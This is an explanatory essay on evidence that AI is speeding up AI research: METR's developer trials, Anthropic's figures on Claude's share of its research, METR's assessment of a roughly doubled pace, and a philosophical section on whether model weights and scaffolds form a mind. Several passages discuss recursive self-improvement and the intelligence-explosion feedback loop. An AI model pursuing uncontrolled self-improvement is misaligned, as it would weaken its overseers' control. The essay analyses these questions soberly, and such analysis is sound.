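
The loop between models and their scaffolds runs mainly inside AI companies, which use their current models to build the next ones. AI may be a tool that helps human researchers get more done while they still run the research, or it may be doing the research itself, in which case a better model is also better at developing its successor. The published evidence on this ranges from randomized trials to company statements that outsiders cannot check.

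### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the best-known trial, which METR ran from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

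The tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model during the trial, could manage tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks.

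METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten people who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, while the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a programmer has two such tasks and eight others that take an hour either way. AI cuts her total from 48 hours to 12, but if she submits only the eight, the trial will show no benefit. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. In addition, people who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying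 how long any one task took.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding these programmers up by early 2026, but it could not measure by how much. Asking the programmers would not settle the matter, because the first group was so wrong about its own speed.

### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures from the first half of 2026 for each stage of the company's work.

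| Stage | What Claude does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026 | Direct and review it |
| Speeding up a small training program | 52-fold speedup, up from 3-fold a year earlier; a skilled person needs 4 to 8 hours for 4-fold | Set the goal and the checks |
| Running a research project | Agents closed 97% of a performance gap; two researchers closed 23% in a week | Chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules |
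| Picking the next step | Beat the researcher's choice in 64% of cases where the researcher had gone astray | Make most of these choices |
| Deciding what is worth studying | Still far behind people | Decide |

By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code used to take half of an engineer's time, doing that half eight times faster makes the whole job only about 1.8 times faster, by Amdahl's law. Reviewing code has already become a bottleneck.

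In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with AI compared with what they would produce without it. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample and its wording. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in that survey as a no.

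The research project is more impressive than the code count because the agents designed every experiment themselves. They spent a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute looking for a way to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. But their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People also controlled the scoring, as they did with the programs that rewrote their own scaffolds.

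The 64% applies only to 129 moments that Anthropic chose because the researcher's next step had turned out badly. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Claude's suggestion would be better about 42% of the time. Another limitation is that the judge was a separate copy of Claude. The trend is still informative, since the best model of November 2025 beat the researcher in only 51% of the same 129 cases, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview in April.

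Anthropic argues that weak judgment need not hold AI back much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may describe most day-to-day work, but in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, two ideas accounted for 88% of the explained gain in efficiency over a decade. If the next such idea has to come from a person, faster testing and fixing will not replace that idea, though it may help people find it sooner.

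In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. None of the work reached the highest level on Anthropic's scale, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

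None of these figures shows whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on training, compute, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to those models.

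The table compares the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
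| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. All the estimates concern well-specified tasks with clear answers. Models already score close to the maximum on many of the tests, which makes further improvement hard to see. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with public models.

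METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add together, progress at twice the earlier pace would have been about 1.2 times that pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025.

It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". So most of the 80% presumably came from AI working under human direction.

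Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that no bottleneck or sharply diminishing return is in sight, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. Estimating the multiplication factor k would require these figures, but they might not settle it, since METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

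METR received no compensation for the work other than free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

### Other causes of the faster pace

Training compute is only part of the compute a laboratory uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which

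software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labor and research compute both double, progress doubles too, but doubling labor alone would multiply it by only 1.46. Measured in logarithms, labor supplies 55% of the gain. If labor and research compute together account for the 80% that METR credits to AI, labor's share of the total falls to 44%. Tadepalli also puts labor's share below half.

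His argument depends on how much research compute grew. Also, if Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was indirectly responsible for both parts.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

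This explanation fits the public scores well and is compatible with METR's view of late 2025. However, METR had seen internal data on reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration. The next year's results should help distinguish the two explanations. A late gain from one training method would leave Anthropic improving at a steady new pace, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should make it speed up again.

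### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The cause must plausibly be AI rather than compute or other inputs.

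In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version described a speedup of more than 2 as plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

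On 10 November, in an amended share-sale filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the observed acceleration was already enough to meet it.

The two positions are closer than they seem. METR measured benchmark scores, while the policy concerns overall capabilities. METR's comparison period also included most of 2025, when coding agents were already in use. If AI had raised the pace a little by then, the speedup over an unassisted pace would be larger than METR's figure.

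Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and that a story about AI that builds itself could attract investors. That is a good reason to want outside checks. But the company's public estimate in August was lower than its private data suggested, so it has not always exaggerated.

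### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published its record of pretraining loss, which shows how fast its models improved but not who or what did the research. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to automate AI research. OpenAI has said that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. So people are still essential to some stages of its research, though the statement does not specify which.

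The division of labor between people and AI is clearer in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve results, since people chose the problems and supplied the tests. But the results cover a few components of Google's systems, so they cannot be compared with an estimate for a whole laboratory.

### Another tool or a faster successor

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were nothing like a separate species. Arvind Narayanan told O'Reilly that he does not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual patterns of technology. AI research has long relied on automation. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives the example of Theano, a program that automated the calculus that researchers had needed to work out for each new network. Theano helped make deep learning possible, and nobody thought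 that the program was redesigning itself.

In September 2026 Narayanan applied this view to Anthropic's chart of AI-led research. He argued that handing tasks to AI does not automate the whole process, and that automating the process would not necessarily speed up progress, let alone cause an intelligence explosion. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving people the essential but hard-to-describe work between tasks. For example, someone has to notice that two teams' results contradict each other, even if neither team was asked to compare them.

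METR's report, published about six weeks later, is evidence against one step of this argument. At Anthropic, handing tasks to AI seems to have coincided with faster progress, at least on benchmarks. Narayanan could answer that benchmarks are a poor guide, since he holds that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

Research could also speed up greatly even with his human bottleneck. Anthropic describes setting direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. If the share were 5%, Amdahl's law would allow research to go up to 20 times faster. At that speed, it would matter little to the rest of the world that AI was still technically a tool.

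On the other reading, a stronger model does more of the research behind its successor, which then does even more. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three links. A more capable model supplies more research labor, the labor increases total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable model. He finds the first link much stronger than he had thought. Claude has become better at speeding up training code, which supports this finding because that work is part of building the next Claude.

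He is less sure of the second link, where a shortage of compute for experiments could hold research back. In the earlier version of his post, Davidson argued that a doubled pace rules out the most severe bottlenecks. This seems too strong, because in the model by Whitfill and Wu, with labor and compute equally important and an elasticity of 0.5, nine times the labor raises research effort 1.8 times, and no amount of labor can more than double it. So the speedup that METR attributes to AI is only just possible if experiments are a severe bottleneck, though it is easier to explain if research compute was growing too. With such a bottleneck, the pace could double once and then barely rise again.

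A better tool and a better AI researcher would both have raised Anthropic's scores, so the scores cannot show how much each contributed. To find out, the company could have some teams keep last year's model for a few months while others use the new one, and test how far its agents get on a major project without human direction. Recruiting the teams might be hard, since METR's programmers were already refusing to give up AI on half of their tasks.

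## Whether the line between a mind and its tools can be drawn

An experiment inside a company could show how much a better model speeds up research. Whether that model is a new researcher or a new tool for existing researchers also depends on where a mind ends, and philosophers have never agreed on that. Their best-known dispute is about whether a man's notebook can be part of his mind.

### Otto's notebook

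Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the museum's address on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. Because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind.

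Clark and Chalmers base their argument on the parity principle, under which a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players need about a second to rotate a shape in their imagination, but only about 0.3 seconds to choose the button and rotate it on the screen. They often rotate it on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. If an implant in a player's brain did the rotating, it would seem to be part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently, since it differs from the implant only in location.

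Clark and Chalmers do not count everything a person uses as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, finds things in it easily and accepts what he reads without question. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is necessary. A guidebook that he consulted once would not qualify. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably not qualify either, except for people who trusted it and were unusually dependent on computers, but a great many people now fit that description.

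One objection is that a real mind consists of what a person can take anywhere, whereas Otto can lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga loses the use of her memory when she sleeps or drinks too much, so what counts is whether the information is usually there when she needs it. On this view, the removal test used earlier for abacuses and chatbots cannot separate a mind from its tools, because taking away the notebook makes Otto less capable just as damaging part of his brain would.

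Yudkowsky's argument about AI depends on the human mind having stayed much the same. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the "intellectual explosion" in recent human evolution may owe as much to language as to changes inside the brain. If language is part of the mind, people have been redesigning their minds since they began inventing words.

### Connected to a mind or part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that Clark sees a thing interacting closely with a mind and concludes that it is part of that mind. They joke that if asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, Clark would answer that it was "coupled to the mathematician". Nerve cells, for example, interact closely with the muscles they control but are not part of them.

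In a reply printed after Adams and Aizawa's chapter, Clark pointed out that a single brain cell doesn't think either, yet brain cells are parts of a system that does. He had only asked when an object becomes part of such a system, and had never said that just any connection would be enough. This is a fair answer to the joke, but Adams and Aizawa also wanted to know what makes a system a thinking one, which Clark's conditions don't explain.

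Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking requires states whose meaning does not come from convention. The word "dog" means what it does because English speakers use it that way. People could not have agreed that certain brain cells would mean "dog", since nobody knows which cells to pick, so the brain's states must get their meaning some other way. Otto's notebook contains only words, so its meaning comes from convention. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no established theory of what counts as thinking, but they believe the evidence favors the view that it happens only inside the brain.

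Their test would probably separate an AI system's weights from its scaffold, because prompts and notes are mostly in ordinary language, while nobody agreed on a meaning for each weight. One could object that the weights only borrow their meaning from human text. But even if the test works, it has nothing to do with speed, because a note that helps an agent find a bug is just as useful however it gets its meaning.

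The philosopher Robert Rupert also places thinking inside the person, but he gives the surroundings a larger role. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) defends "embedded" cognition, in which thinking depends heavily on things outside the person. Someone alone in a room with her best friend can find him by looking for signs of life, without comparing every object with a detailed mental picture of him. The room makes her problem easier without becoming part of her mind. Similarly, a historian needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s to fully understand the German invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert argues that scientists should prefer the embedded view unless the extended view explains more, because the embedded view requires less change to existing theory.

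In a later book, Rupert drew the boundary around the relatively durable system that a person brings to one task after another. Wilson, reviewing the book in *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, objects that some systems may last longer than others. Psychologists have learned a lot by studying durable ones, but a brief combination of person and tool could still be a system. Wilson also doubts that scientists need a general rule for drawing the boundary, since they have managed without one so far.

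Using durability to separate an AI's mind from its tools gives an odd result. A company may replace the weights every few months while keeping the same handbook and much of the same scaffold, which would make the weights the temporary part.

### Notebooks for language models

A language model has a problem much like Otto's. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that a bare model's working memory is the text in its context window, and its long-term knowledge is in its weights, which only further training can change. To remember something new from one task to the next, the model needs storage outside the weights.

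In 2025 Clark applied his view to AI in "Extending Minds with Generative AI". He argued that people have always combined their brains with outside resources, and that language models could be a new one. One of his examples was Go, where human players began to make more original moves after programs surpassed them. Professionals play their matches without those programs, so at least some of what they learned passed the removal test. Clark also wanted people to learn when to trust an AI and when to question it.

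That is sensible advice, but Otto never questions his notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatically accepting AI's answers as the main way human-AI teams go wrong. By the original conditions, then, someone who believes everything a chatbot tells her has a better claim to an extended mind than someone who uses it well and is therefore only consulting it.

Clark has also considered whether an AI can have an extended mind of its own. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected a GPT model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words in total, and named the result Digital Andy. For each question, an app searched the database for similar passages and passed them to the model. They concluded that Digital Andy did not qualify as an extended AI. The accountant's agent in the earlier example is a better candidate, because the model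 itself chose what to look up, as Otto does. GPT-6 Astra with the saved reasoning it needed in ARC-AGI-3 may be a better candidate still, since the model wrote that reasoning and had it available at every move.

Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, makes a stronger claim, that a model with an indexed set of files is a different cognitive system and not just a model with a tool. The argument concerns how fast the model can find things. If an entry could be on any of N pages, finding it takes an average of

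(N + 1) / 2 page reads

If the pages have an index in which each entry page points to b others, it takes at most about

log_b(N) + 1 page reads

For a million pages and b = 100, the index reduces the number of reads from about 500,000 to 4. In an experiment with 500 random entries on 50 pages, GPT-4o-mini typically read 21 pages without an index and one page with it.

A person gets the same savings from any library with a catalog, so they cannot show that the files are part of the model's mind. The model also sometimes ignored its files. When Mainen gave it 200 familiar encyclopedia facts and a two-level index, it often kept producing answers from its training until it ran out of budget, and it got only 27% right. Mainen accepts that a model that ignores its files is not an extended system. The same model with the same kind of index would therefore form one system with its files when it looked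 up random codes, but not when it looked up familiar facts.

*Memory in the Loop* (2026) proposes speed as the dividing line. An agent can consult a store inside its own program in about 0.1 milliseconds, while a store on a network takes about 110. The paper treats the fast store as memory the agent has, provided the agent consults it regularly, and the slow one as a tool the agent calls. But if a step of reasoning takes two seconds, the slow store adds only about 5% to that time. Clark and Chalmers had also argued against drawing the line by speed. They imagined a woman, Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She takes longer to recall a museum's address, but she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street.

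### Tyler's augmented humans

In the 2008 debate, Tim Tyler told Yudkowsky to treat a person and her computers as a single system, in which neurons do some of the processing and machines do the rest. He wrote that people fill their brains with culture and then add machines, so anyone who looks only at the neurons misses the part that is changing. On this view, the system that designs computers has been improving itself for decades, and using AI to build AI continues the process.

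*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) finds a similar pattern in AI systems. People moved mental work out of their heads into speech, writing, print and computers, and engineers are now moving it out of a model's weights into stored memories, reusable skills and scaffolds. Developers also move work the other way when they train a scaffold's procedures into the weights.

Yudkowsky called the boundaries of his five levels "semi-arbitrary" and said that he had to draw them somewhere. A commenter pointed out that brains grow new cells, and that blind people who read Braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that he thought the brain's methods of adapting had stayed constant, not its wiring. The commenter replied that nobody knows whether those methods are constant either.

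Tyler is right that people and computers together keep improving, and the fact that computers are outside the skull doesn't refute him. But calling them one system doesn't mean that all its parts improve at the same rate. An engineer whose computer is a million times faster than her grandmother's still reads at about the same speed as her grandmother did. To predict how fast the system will progress, we need to know which parts are improving and which are slowing the rest. Yudkowsky's levels don't provide this information either, since an AI can rewrite part of its mind and gain almost nothing.

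A more useful question is how improving a particular part affects later research. We can ask this about a lens or a brain without first deciding which belongs to a mind.

### Four tests for any part

*Reach* is the share of later research that goes faster when a part improves. Suppose a biology laboratory spends 5% of its time looking through microscopes, 60% thinking and 35% waiting for cells to grow. By Amdahl's law, microscopes that worked ten times faster would speed up the research by about 5%, while minds that worked ten times faster would make the research about 2.2 times as fast. But reach understates the value of tools that make new kinds of work possible. People could not have seen microbes without a microscope, however much they thought.

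*Feedback* means that the work a part supports can also change that part. Almost everything people make has some feedback, because science eventually improves its own instruments, but the delays vary widely. A coding agent can edit its scaffold within minutes, while a biologist who needs a better microscope may wait years for engineers to design one.

The brain is a harder case, since learning changes it every day but hardly affects its basic design. Tyler argued that minds had helped design brains for millions of years, because people chose their mates partly for intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that no cavewoman ever chose a man because a slight change in his visual cortex might make further improvements possible. The feedback loop Tyler described was real, but it was slow and nobody was planning the next step.

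*Copying* is how quickly an improvement can spread from one place to others. One commenter in the debate noted that people can copy knowledge from one another but not the ability to think, and that AIs may not share this limit. A company that has trained better weights can load them onto all its suitable computers. The design of a better microscope can spread just as quickly, but somebody still has to build each microscope.

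A *bottleneck* is an unimproved part that still limits the pace. Bottlenecks are closely related to reach, because if improving one part sped up every step equally, nothing would hold research back. In the biology laboratory, 35% of the time is spent waiting for cells and 5% at the microscope. Faster minds shorten neither, so they can never make the research more than 2.5 times as fast.

The entries in this table are rough judgments.

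| Part | Reach | Feedback | Copying | What still limits the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope | Narrow | Over years, through engineers | Somebody must build each one | Samples, experiments and thinking |
| Writing | Broad: records, plans and long arguments | Writers invent better notation, usually over generations | Texts copy easily; each reader needs years to learn | Reading speed and work that happens off the page |
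| Human brain | Nearly all human thinking | Learning is fast; the basic design barely changes | Impossible so far | Experiments and slow communication |
| Scaffold | Most steps its agents take | Within minutes | Immediate | The ability of the weights |
| Model weights | Nearly all of the AI's thinking | Through training, often over weeks or months | Immediate, given enough chips | Compute, experiments and human decisions |
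| Training algorithm | None until the next training run, then as broad as the weights | New code is quick to write but may need a long run to test | The code copies at once; the benefit waits for training | Compute and data |
| Chip factory | All calculation | Over years | Somebody must build each one | Construction, equipment and chip designs |

### Where the tests agree and where they split

The tests of reach, feedback and copying all separate the microscope from the model weights. A microscope speeds up a few kinds of work, changes slowly and has to be made in a factory. Weights affect nearly everything an AI does, and its developers can retrain them and copy the result. If these were the only two cases, the three tests together would make a good definition of a mind.

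The human brain is a counterexample to that definition. Everyone agrees that it is part of a mind, and it has very broad reach, but research has barely changed its design and nobody can copy it. A scaffold does much better on feedback and copying, although many engineers would call it a tool. So these tests measure how much improving something could contribute to a feedback loop, not whether it is a mind. That contribution may be smaller for a mind that nobody can redesign than for an easily edited tool.

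The answer also depends on who is doing the research. A factory's chips have a much wider effect when the researchers' own minds run on them, as in Yudkowsky's Intel example.

The tests give conflicting results in a different way for a training algorithm, which can be copied immediately but has no effect until the next training run. They also conflict for writing, because a page is easy to copy but the ability to read it is not.

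Every part in the table has a bottleneck, so bottlenecks do not separate minds from tools. They do, however, matter most for predicting the pace of improvement.

### Kind or degree

Each of these tests measures a matter of degree rather than giving a clean yes or no. Reach is a fraction, feedback takes a certain amount of time, and copying takes some amount of resources. If an agent edits its scaffold in ten minutes and engineers take five years to redesign a microscope, the scaffold's feedback is about 260,000 times as fast, but this is still a difference in degree.

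The best version of Yudkowsky's case is that an AI differs in kind because its research can change every part of it that does the thinking, while human research has always relied on the brain, a part with very broad reach whose design it could not change. This version keeps his protected level without assuming where a mind ends. But the difference is one of kind only if human research can never change the brain's design. Education already changes brains within limits, and genetic engineering might one day change their design over generations. An AI's weights can change within months, which is a large difference in degree.

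Model weights are new, though, because they have broad reach in the work AI can do and researchers can also retrain and copy them. Writing and brains had broad reach too, but every reader had to learn writing separately, and nobody could redesign or copy a brain. Tyler's single system of people and machines therefore has a new kind of part, even if it was improving itself all along.

A difference in degree can also have an abrupt effect. Fermi built the 57th layer of his reactor from the same materials as the 56 below it, but adding that layer raised k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, above 1. Greater reach, faster feedback and easier copying can each strengthen an AI's improvement loop, but none of them guarantees that it will cross a similar threshold.
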